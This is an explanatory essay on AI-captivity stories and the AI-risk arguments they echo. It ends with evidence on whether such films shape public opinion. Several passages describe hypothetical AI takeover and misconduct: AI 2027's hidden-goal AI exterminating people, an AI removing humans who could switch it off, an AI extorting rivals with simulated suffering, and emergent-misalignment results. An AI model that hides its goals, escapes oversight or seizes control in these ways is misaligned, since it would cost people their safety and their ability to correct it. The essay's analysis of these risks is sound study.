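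AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes both stages. In the darker of its two endings, an AI that secretly doesn't share its makers' goals needs workers in 2028 to build its factories. It recruits them with enormous salaries, so nobody has to lock them in, and tells them what to do through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2029 there are enough robots that nearly everyone is obsolete.

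Some economists would object that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could do more than a person with the same energy. Suppose trading with a farmer is worth one unit a year to the AI, but covering his farm with machines would yield a thousand. Trading with him is better for the AI than ignoring him, but taking the farm is better still. The AI would also have a reason to stop relying on people who could switch it off.

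The suggestion that a superintelligence might keep people as pets dates back to at least 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Yudkowsky and Soares's answer in the book is much the same as their answer about symmetry. They argue that even if an AI wanted something like a pet, humans as they are now would be unlikely to be the best option. People who wanted animals for company bred wolves into dogs, and then bred the dogs into whatever shapes they liked.

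AI 2027 ends with pets of this kind. In 2029 most people live on a generous basic income and spend their time on extraordinarily good entertainment. In mid-2030 the AI wants the space they take up, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and hunts the rest with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies in case they are useful. By 2035 bioengineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in imitation offices all day, reading reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving of it. This satisfies some of the drives the AI picked up in training.

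The corgi people aren't human beings or copies of them, and nobody is running the stored brain scans, so this isn't quite an AI-captivity story. It is still surprisingly close to *The Amazing Digital Circus*, whose captives are brain scans that Caine did run. Caine wants applause from people he didn't create, while the AI in AI 2027 accepts approval from creatures it made. If training left an AI wanting human approval, it might turn out like Caine, but it could more easily make creatures that approve of it than earn approval from humans, so this seems a weak reason to expect human captives.

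### How much would it have to care?

Care is a different sort of motive, because an AI that cares about people does need them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI "has to care about us at least a little" to keep us alive and well, but they doubt that anyone knows how to build one that does.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put some hope in AIs caring for people. *On Geoffrey Hinton, Donna Haraway’s Dog, and the Future of AI* (Piotrowska, 2025) quotes him telling a conference in Las Vegas that AIs might come to have "something like a maternal instinct" and that otherwise "we're toast." Hinton wasn't proposing that anyone should be locked up, but the robots in "With Folded Hands" have a similar instinct, and they won't let an adult use a kitchen knife. An AI would need to care about what people want for themselves as well as whether they are safe.

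If a superintelligence cared even slightly about people, that might be enough to keep them alive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in reply to Soares's post that sparing humanity would take very few of a superintelligence's resources. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that needing few resources isn't a reason for an AI to spare people. He noted that Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it, although $77 was about the same fraction of his fortune.

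Neither side can settle this, because it depends on whether training leaves an AI with a trace of concern for people or none at all. If Christiano is right, the result could be a mild captivity in which people live more or less as they please, but keep the planet only because the AI allows it. The closest example in the stories is probably Zion after Neo's truce with the machines.

### Minds made for experiments

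Lem's Professor Corcoran keeps minds in boxes to see whether they can live on recorded signals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described an AI that might do something similar to learn about human psychology. It might simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in whatever situations it wanted to study, and delete them afterwards. Bostrom called this "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet other intelligent species. That could repeat the suffering of all the wild animals that have ever lived.

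The indifference argument doesn't rule this out. An AI that doesn't care about people wouldn't keep them in caverns, but it also wouldn't care what happens to the people in its simulations.

Mind crime depends on two doubtful assumptions, that a simulated person can have experiences and that the AI would need such a detailed simulation. Weather forecasters make useful predictions without simulating every molecule of air. In "The Tunnel Under the World", a good statistical model might have given Dorchin sales forecasts nearly as accurate as those from his town of copied minds. If conscious people are rarely the most efficient way to make symmetrical objects, they may rarely be the most efficient way to make predictions either. An AI could still create many conscious people before it found a better method.

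Pohl's story and Galouye's *Simulacron-3* come closest to this argument, although humans run the simulations in both. Dorchin is more like Bostrom's AI than AM is, because he acts without malice.

### Threats and spite

Mind crime is one of several dangers that researchers on s-risk study. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth to date. The five prisoners in Ellison's story are tormented for 109 years each, or 545 years in total, which is terrible but far below that scale. Sotala and Gloor had in mind a future in which minds fill the galaxy, and they cite an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ of them. If one in a trillion of these minds were in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, or about 85 times the number of people ever born.

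They do cite Ellison in a footnote, but as an illustration of human cruelty. His story appears with *Black Mirror*'s "White Christmas" as an example of how a future society might keep criminals alive to punish them for ever. They also worry about enormous online games full of conscious non-player characters who exist only for players to hurt.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by cause. In incidental cases, suffering is a by-product of something that people or AIs want for other reasons, and mind crime would belong here. Natural s-risks would arise without anyone's involvement. Agential cases, in which somebody causes the suffering on purpose, are the closest to a story with a captor.

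An AI could cause suffering on purpose without enjoying it. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence in conflict with another powerful agent that wants to prevent suffering. The superintelligence might create large numbers of suffering minds, or threaten to, to extort concessions. The captives would be hostages, and their captor would be willing to release them if the other side gave in. Building an AI to minimise suffering therefore gives its rivals a reason to cause some.

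The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, is working on ways to make such conflicts less destructive. It studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off. One version gives an AI an extra, harmless thing to care about, such as Baumann's example of a platinum sphere of one exact size. If the AI minds the existence of such a sphere as much as it minds torture, a blackmailer can threaten to make one instead of threatening torture. If the threat fails and the blackmailer carries it out, the result is a harmless sphere. This works only if the AI really does mind the sphere and the blackmailer has no reason to prefer threatening torture.

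The charity also studies spite like AM's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that if AIs do turn out misaligned, its researchers would rather they were indifferent than malicious. The agenda is about how language models acquire traits such as sadism and spitefulness. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Traits that appear together in the text may also appear together in the model, so training it in one bad habit could bring out the traits that go with it.

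There is some evidence for this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to code about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans.

This weakens the claim, in Eden and others, that a hostile AI is simply a human fantasy about machines. Language models learn from what humans write, and humans write a good deal about hatred. Still, a chatbot that says villainous things is far from a superintelligence that would use resources to keep people in pain. Few people are studying the question. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the charity planned to add one to three researchers to its experimental work in 2026.

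### When a goal is almost right

People who study near misses think an AI with an almost correct goal could produce a worse result than one with a completely wrong goal, because an AI whose goal is unrelated to human values has no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer.

The simplest example is a reversed sign. Suppose an AI has learned an accurate measure of what people value, *V*, and is built to maximise it. A misplaced minus sign would make it maximise −*V* instead, and it would use everything it knew about people to find the outcomes they would most hate. OpenAI reported a very small accident of this kind in 2019, when a bug reversed the score while its researchers were training a language model on human ratings. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent text that was almost all sexually explicit. The researchers were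 asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

AM makes more sense as an AI whose objective has had its sign reversed, so that it maximizes the suffering it was meant to minimize, than as an angry one. It knows exactly what each prisoner would find unbearable and inflicts it. Ellison wasn't thinking of this mechanism, and his AM has reasons for its hatred, but he described fairly well how such a machine would behave.

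Reducing Suffering, a website by the researcher Brian Tomasik, describes a milder case alongside the reversed sign. An AI meant to fill the universe with happy creatures gets their minds slightly wrong, and they suffer from depression or other mental illnesses. Each would suffer much less than a victim of the reversed sign, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering, but there would be a great many of them.

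An AI might also copy the wrong human values. Sotala and Gloor point out that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might give women improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record could decide that propriety mattered more than relieving pain. "Friendship Is Optimal" is the best match for this kind of mistake, though most of the ponies are happy. Hanna, who designs the story's AI, gets nearly everything right, but the AI turns people into ponies because of what she got wrong.

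Yudkowsky has suggested avoiding the worst of these outcomes by never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that no small error could reverse it. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious goal to fall back on if the main one fails a safety test. They also recommend ordinary alignment research, and don't think the danger of a near miss is a reason to stop trying to align AI with human values.

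### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on the forum LessWrong that amounts to a captivity story in which the reader could be a captive. He imagined a future superintelligence that wants to help humanity. Each day before it exists, people die whom it could have saved, so it wants people in the past to have worked harder on creating it. It might therefore resolve to punish anyone who knew it could exist and didn't help. If they had died, it could simulate them and torture the copies. The purpose of the threat would be to frighten people who worked this out in advance into helping.

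Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. He later said that he hadn't believed the argument, but thought it irresponsible to publish something that would harm its readers if it were true. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because the threat Roko described would endanger only people who had heard of it.

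Few academic philosophers have written about the basilisk, but most people who work on the kind of decision theory behind it reject the argument. On the ordinary view, a rational agent considers only what its action will cause. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not. Torturing a copy of someone who didn't help would use computing power and couldn't change the past, so the AI wouldn't do it.

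Roko relied on a different theory, which Yudkowsky had been developing. Under this theory, an agent should follow the policy it would most want others to have predicted. Let *q* be the chance that the threat makes a given person help, *g* what the AI gains if they do, and *c* what it loses by punishing them if they don't. The policy of punishing people is then worth *qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*. If someone ignores threats of this kind, *q* is zero and the AI just loses *c*. So the theory that might lead an AI to make threats also implies that people should be the sort who don't give in to them.

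The prediction is the weakest part of the argument. The AI's policy could influence someone in 2010 only if that person could predict it well enough for their fear to depend on what the AI would really do. Someone reading a forum post can't predict a superintelligence that well. They can only guess, and they would make the same guess whether or not the AI ever punished anyone, so the AI gains nothing by punishing people. There are also many possible AIs, and one of them might punish people who did help. Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God just in case he exists, has a similar problem because there are many possible gods.

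The basilisk tortures people, like AM in Ellison's story, and does it by simulating copies of them, as in "White Christmas." AM's motive is more coherent, though, because it tortures people for its own satisfaction, whether or not anyone expected it to.

### Losing control without a jailer

These arguments all involve an AI that does something to people, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing it.

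The argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Wages account for around 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably healthy and cooperative. If AIs can do the work more cheaply, companies that keep employing people lose to companies that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people who live on them lose influence. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence what voters think and what governments allow, which makes it harder for people to use one part of society to correct another.

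In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than ever but no longer decide much. In the more severe one, they can't afford land, energy or perhaps food, because AIs can use these resources more profitably. Some things would still be cheap, including entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters. People might then live mostly in simulated worlds because they couldn't afford much else, a bit like the poorer Copies in *Permutation City*. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this situation to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed for purposes they can't understand.

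No mind runs the confinement, so this isn't captivity in the sense used here. "The Machine Stops" is by far the closest story. Nobody is really in charge there either, and Vashti stays in her room because her whole society is organized around people staying in theirs. *The Matrix* also has people kept like cattle, but there machines run the confinement.

A comfortable captivity would resemble the ending of "With Folded Hands", without the brain operations. People would be safe and well off but have nothing they needed to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists this possibility as an "i-risk", after *ikigai*, the Japanese word for a reason to live.

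Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks events are unlikely to unfold as accounts of gradual decline suggest. He argues that in these accounts nearly all the feedback makes matters worse and societies slide towards disaster without organising against it, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He expects political conflict over AI to start well before machines run everything, and thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval, much as a rumour can cause a bank run.

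This is a good reason to doubt that events would unfold as smoothly as the story suggests, but a weaker reason to doubt the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that the pressures in each part of society would undermine resistance in the others. Conflict could also speed up the process, for example if rival countries each handed more decisions to AI for fear of losing to the other.

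### How speculative is all this?

Some sceptics think the discussion has got too far ahead of the evidence. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called the book's central thesis unproven, because the book can't settle how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared safety proposals to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars, and called the context "absurdly speculative". His remarks appear in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptics' views by two of their opponents.

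Littman's comparison is a weaker argument against safety research than it once was, because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on and have found some of them deceiving their users. It is a better argument against detailed predictions of what a superintelligence would do after it had won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers sceptics by noting that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. But this example shows only that a strange threat can be real, and many others have turned out not to be.

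Captivity is more speculative than extinction because it requires both a takeover and a reason for the AI to keep people or copy them. If a takeover had a one in ten chance of happening, and one takeover in twenty led to captivity, the chance of captivity would be one in 200. Nobody knows the real figures. People who study s-risks mostly reply that something so bad is worth some effort to prevent even if it is very unlikely, which is reasonable as long as there is some basis for the estimated probability.

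They are also wary of treating one vivid case as typical. In an overview for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann warned that people tend to do this with whichever example comes to mind most easily, and he briefly listed many scenarios instead of describing one at length.

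## Do these stories change what the public believes about AI risk?

Nobody has shown that stories about AI holding people captive make the public more or less afraid of AI. Films do seem to affect what people picture when they hear the term "AI", and they may affect the opinions of keen science fiction fans. But researchers have mostly studied science fiction in general, or robots, and they did most of this research before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the public had never used anything like it.

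Arguments about whether films have scared the public often run together three claims:

1. Many people have seen films and series about dangerous AI.
2. People who see more of them hold different views about AI.
3. The films are the reason for those views.

Researchers can easily show that people have seen the films. It is harder to show that regular viewers think differently about AI risk, and harder still to show that the films caused the difference.

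### How many people have seen them?

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of Americans had seen none of several films about AI, among them *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In the paper's own survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, conducted in July 2019, 40% said they had learned about AI from films or TV shows, compared with 45% from social media, 42% from television reports and 13% from using products with AI in them. People could name several sources, so the figures don't show how much anyone took from films. One American respondent did connect fiction with AI risk, asking whether nobody else watched science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly".

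Surveys like this mostly leave out children, and so miss much of the enormous audience of *The Amazing Digital Circus*.

How readily people think of films when asked about AI depends on the question. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes an earlier study in which most participants, asked for their impressions of AI, described watching science fiction films, including *The Matrix*. But when Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind, only 11% mentioned science fiction (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). *Terminator* led with 35 people, followed by *I, Robot* with 15. *The Matrix* isn't among the most common answers they list, which go down to *Star Trek* with five mentions. The captivity story mentioned most often was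 therefore probably *I, Robot* (2004), in which a central computer orders people to stay in their homes for their own safety.

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report warning that inaccurate stories about AI could affect how the technology develops and how governments regulate it. Kelley and colleagues quote the report as saying that stories about AI in the English-speaking West have "a tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes". The report assessed the stories but didn't measure their effect on audiences.

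*Scary Robots*, published by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in January 2019, reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. The survey described eight possible futures, four meant as hopes and four as fears. People who had never heard of AI skipped the questions about these futures.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
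| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Let us live for ever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Cave and colleagues asked whether people had met these ideas "in the media or in conversation", so someone who knew about powerful computers might have read about them in a newspaper rather than in fiction. None of the eight futures in their survey involves captivity. The closest is probably an AI that pleases people so well that they prefer it to each other, which is roughly how "Friendship Is Optimal" begins. That future worried 51% of people, while an AI that becomes the perfect friend worried only 30%. Both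 descriptions could easily fit the same AI, but people seem to have disliked it more when the description mentioned what it might do to their other relationships.

Before reading any of this, 622 people had explained in their own words what AI was. Only 14 of them, about 2%, mentioned fiction.

### Do science fiction viewers think differently?

In a University of Delaware survey of 1,900 Americans, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch any. The frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if films frightened people.

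The films probably didn't cause this gap either. Brewer and colleagues analysed what seems to be the same survey and found no significant relationship between science fiction viewing and support for AI after controlling for gender, education, income, politics, trust in scientific authority and reliance on technology. People who like technology presumably watch more science fiction and also think better of AI.

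A single survey can't show whether the viewing or the opinion came first, so Brewer's team interviewed 1,205 of the same people again six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, and viewing on four levels from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up in viewing went with a 0.02-point increase in support, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference between the lightest and heaviest viewers was therefore 0.06 points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.24, which is small even at the top of the range. The difference between the lightest and heaviest users of technology news was larger, at 0.30 points. News coverage at the time was more often hopeful than alarming, and people who followed it became more favourable.

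The near-zero average combines two opposing effects. Watching science fiction was associated with growing support for AI among people who followed technology news closely, and with falling support among people who often talked about technology with friends and family. Based on the study's coefficients, a daily viewer who follows technology news nearly every day but hardly ever discusses technology would end up 0.6 points more favourable than a similar person who rarely watches science fiction. A daily viewer who discusses technology nearly every day but ignores the news would end up 0.75 points less favourable.

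Brewer and colleagues had suggested beforehand that hopeful news might help people see fictional AI in a good light, and that conversation might bring up the frightening examples. That is plausible, but few people are at either extreme, and adding these combinations of fiction with news and conversation to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 48.5% to only 49.3%. They also asked about science fiction in general, so watching *Star Trek* counted the same as watching *The Matrix*.

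*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. Science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI art but also more likely to believe that the generators would take people's jobs. They may just have expected the technology to have larger effects, both good and bad.

Differences between countries are another reason to doubt that films explain much. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, 33% of Canadians and 30% of Americans gave a worried answer, compared with 14% of South Koreans, 11% of Nigerians and 9% of Indians. Hollywood films reach all five countries. The comparison is rough, because survey panels in Nigeria and India over-represent city dwellers, and Indian respondents are known for giving answers they think will please. But the threefold difference between Canada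 and Nigeria seems too large to explain by how many people have seen films like *The Terminator*.

### What happened when researchers showed people films

Only an experiment can separate the effect of a film from differences in who chooses to watch it. Researchers have run few such experiments, and most used less than a whole film.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction caused public opposition to autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". They published the study in 2018 and described it in an article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. Some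 people also read the phrase "killer robots" where others read a neutral one.

Neither asking about films first nor using the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that the phrase didn't change support for a campaign to ban the weapons. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this a strong effect, though their summary doesn't give its size, and it appeared only among the most devoted fans.

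I̶t is worth being careful with that result.

The researchers couldn't control what people had watched over their lives, so they tested only the effect of the reminder experimentally. Also, an effect found in one subgroup after the main tests found nothing often fails to replicate. The result doesn't contradict the Delaware survey, though, because a science fiction fan can want more AI and still oppose arming it.

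In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, a nationally representative sample of Americans read a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. The text came with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs such as *Terminator*'s Skynet, or with no picture. The text changed how much people supported AI, but the pictures alone did not. The combination had some effect, according to Brewer and colleagues. Support was lowest among people who got the alarming text with the menacing film AIs, and highest among those who got the hopeful text with friendly robots. Film images may therefore strengthen a warning about AI.

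In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch an entire film, either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a comedy about time travel with no robots in it. The students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were hardly any more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, and neither was statistically significant.

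The researchers put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. Both of these links are only correlations. Since the overall effect was close to zero, the researchers suggested that a clearer idea of the robots might also have put some people off.

The experiment had so few students that it could have missed the film making them up to a third of a point less willing or up to two thirds of a point more willing. An experiment would need far more people, roughly 1,600 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small shift in opinion, such as a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people worried about AI.

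The psychologist Andrew Brandt seems to have come closest to testing a captivity story. For a short report, *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students part of "White Christmas", the *Black Mirror* episode about a copied mind made to run its owner's house. One group saw only the copy learning what it was, a clip of about four and a half minutes. A second group also saw it left for weeks with nothing to do, and a third saw it go on to work as a servant.

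Students who saw all three parts sympathized more with the copy than those who saw only the first, but the groups' general opinions didn't differ. On average, students doubted that humanity would be better off with sentient AI and agreed that people shouldn't treat it cruelly. Every group saw at least the beginning of the captivity, so the experiment can't show what students would have thought if they had seen none of it. Another 67 students started the survey but didn't finish. If unsympathetic students were more likely to quit when shown the longer clips, that could explain some of the difference in sympathy.

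"White Christmas" also has a human jailer, and the prisoner is an AI. No published experiment seems to have shown people *The Matrix*, Ellison's story or any other story with an AI captor and then measured their views on AI risk.

Even a large experiment of that kind could measure only how one more film affects people who have already absorbed decades of them. It would miss the cumulative effect, which is part of what people worry about. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group who had never heard of killer robots, which would be very hard to find because even people who haven't seen *The Terminator* generally know what it is about.

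### Can a story be evidence?

In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like *The Matrix*, the *Terminator* films or Asimov's robots. He explained why he didn't want to start the discussion from fiction. Fictional evidence is a story that someone treats as an observed case when judging what is likely. People can do this even when they know the story is invented.

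An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. The Wachowskis could have made *The Matrix* whether or not real AIs are likely to enslave anyone, so the film's existence isn't evidence either way.

Yudkowsky argued partly that storytellers, unlike forecasters, need characters, a conflict and usually some hope of winning. He quoted Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A storyteller also has to choose one outcome at every turn, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. If a plot has ten turns and each has an 80% chance of going the way the author chose, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of happening as told. Readers don't notice the plot becoming less likely, and the extra details tend to make it more convincing to them.

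He also thought that people who start from a film don't move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Similarly, someone who starts from *The Matrix* may drop the pods and the batteries but keep the assumption that machines would have some use for people.

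Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that science fiction writers have already thought a lot about the future and that it would be wasteful to ignore their work. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden's report for policy makers, is scornful about robot uprisings but accepts that some stories have greatly helped people understand how an AI might behave. Philosophers also regularly use very short invented stories, such as Descartes's demon and Nozick's experience machine, and readers don't generally object that the events never happened.

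I think both sides are mostly right, because they are talking about different uses of a story.

A story can draw attention to a possibility or expose a hole in a plan, and readers can check its reasoning for themselves. "Friendship Is Optimal" shows, step by step, how an AI could end up holding people captive even though its goal doesn't mention captivity. The power plant in *The Matrix* doesn't hold up to the same kind of check. But a story can't show how likely its events are. Yudkowsky evidently sees some use in invented cases, since his 2025 book with Soares spends several chapters on a fictional AI called Sable.

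Most of the experiments don't test his complaint very well, because they measured whether people were for or against a technology, and he was concerned with what people imagine. The evidence on what people imagine supports him a bit more. *Robot & Frank* changed how clearly students could picture a care robot without changing whether they wanted one. When Cave and colleagues asked people to explain AI, a quarter mentioned robots, which the researchers attributed partly to films. They worried that this would make people think about robots with guns and overlook biased algorithms.

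### When the comparison makes the risk look silly

Films might also have the opposite effect, if people stop listening to a warning about AI because they recognise the plot. One Australian in the survey by Kelley and colleagues wrote "Machines taking over humans!!:) on a serious note", then discussed face recognition.

Eden complained that critics of AI risk often attack film plots instead of the actual arguments, and that some have even attributed those plots to researchers who had explicitly rejected them. *The Matrix* is a particularly easy target because its machines use captive humans as batteries. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen treats cautious people as Luddites or communists in his 2023 manifesto for faster technological progress, and links their views to *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

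Dismissing an AI risk because a silly film depicts something similar treats fiction as evidence against the risk, but the film doesn't make the risk any less likely. For example, the argument that AI could harm people out of indifference doesn't depend on machines wanting anything from them, so pointing out that the people in *The Matrix* would make bad batteries doesn't weaken it.

These examples show that people use the comparison to dismiss the risk, but not that it persuades anyone. Supporters of autonomous weapons had accused campaigners of using popular culture to scare people. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, however, reading the phrase "killer robots" did not reduce opposition to the weapons, which suggests that the phrase didn't make the campaign sound ridiculous. But the phrase is fairly mild, and it doesn't tell people that they have been watching too many films. A better test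 would give people the same warning with and without a comparison to *The Matrix*, and nobody seems to have run one.

A film reference might also frighten some people and amuse others. If those reactions cancelled out, researchers who reported only the average would find no effect, even though the reference had affected many people.

### A president watches *Mission: Impossible*

In at least one documented case, a film added to an official's worries about AI. In October 2023 the Associated Press reported that President Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel in the opening scenes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty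 more to worry about".

The "if" matters because Biden had other reasons to worry about AI. Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a few seconds of someone's voice could be turned into a fake conversation. Biden had also been meeting scientists and company heads about AI for months. The report of the film's effect relies on the impression of one aide, who was speaking as Biden signed an executive order on AI and had good reason to tell a good story. The Entity, the AI in the film, also doesn't hold anyone captive. Still, this example is better documented than most, because someone who was in the room described how the film affected Biden.

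### American opinion in late 2026

Two recent polls suggest that most Americans are uneasy about AI, though the questions did not mention captivity. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

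Opinion seems to have been more evenly balanced in 2019, when 21% of the Americans surveyed by Kelley and colleagues expected AI to be mostly good for society and 17% expected it to be mostly bad. Most of the others thought it could go either way. The survey questions are too different for an exact comparison, but if opinion has become more negative since then, old films are a poor explanation, because *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) were just as available in 2019. At most, progress in AI may have made people take these films more seriously.

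Direct experience with AI is another possible explanation for the public's fears about it. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey found that the British public became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as people understood and used AI more. By then, a third of people were using chatbots at least once a month. The two trends may be unrelated, but the survey is evidence against the idea that people fear AI only because they know it from films.

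News coverage may also affect what the public believes about AI. In 2020, people who followed technology news became more favourable to AI, when 55% of the coverage presented it as progress and 33% as a danger. If coverage has become darker since, it could now be making people less favourable.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who tell Quinnipiac they are concerned about human survival may simply believe the warnings of those who build AI.

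The wording of the question probably matters too. It is easy to say you are "somewhat concerned" when a pollster has just raised the end of humanity. When Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans in 2020 what came to mind about AI, without suggesting answers, only 56 mentioned it taking over or ending the world.

Pollsters could learn more by asking people for their reasons. When Young and Carpenter did this for autonomous weapons, only a few people mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. Those objections don't depend on a film, although people don't always know where their fears come from.

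## Have the stories affected anything besides opinion?

Some people with delusions have taken details of their beliefs from stories about captivity, and stories about AI may have made some AI models behave worse in tests. Nobody has shown that a film made a healthy person delusional, or that captivity stories in particular changed how a model behaves.

### *The Matrix* in court

Tonda Lynn Ansley, an Ohio woman who killed her landlady in 2002, believed that she was living in something like the Matrix. The court found her not guilty by reason of insanity, and she went to a psychiatric hospital, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site. The site also describes the cases of Vadim Mieseges, a Californian who said he had been living in a simulated world when he killed his landlady, and Joshua Cooke, who nearly made the same argument after murdering his parents in Virginia but pleaded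 guilty.

Lawyers call this the "Matrix defence", though it is an ordinary insanity plea based on an unusual delusion. The rules vary by state, but under most of them the plea depends on whether a mental illness stopped the defendant from understanding what they were doing, or that it was wrong. The film is relevant only as part of the description of the illness. Someone merely convinced by Bostrom's simulation argument would still know that killing is wrong, so the plea wouldn't help them.

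According to We Got This Covered, the plea rests on the belief that nothing a person does in a simulation is morally or legally real. That belief contradicts the film, in which anyone who dies inside the simulation also dies outside it.

### Believing one is on television

Psychiatrists have written more about a related delusion named after *The Truman Show* (1998). In the film, a man discovers that his home town is a television set and that everyone he knows is an actor. His captor is a human director rather than an AI, but his position is much like Neo's before the red pill.

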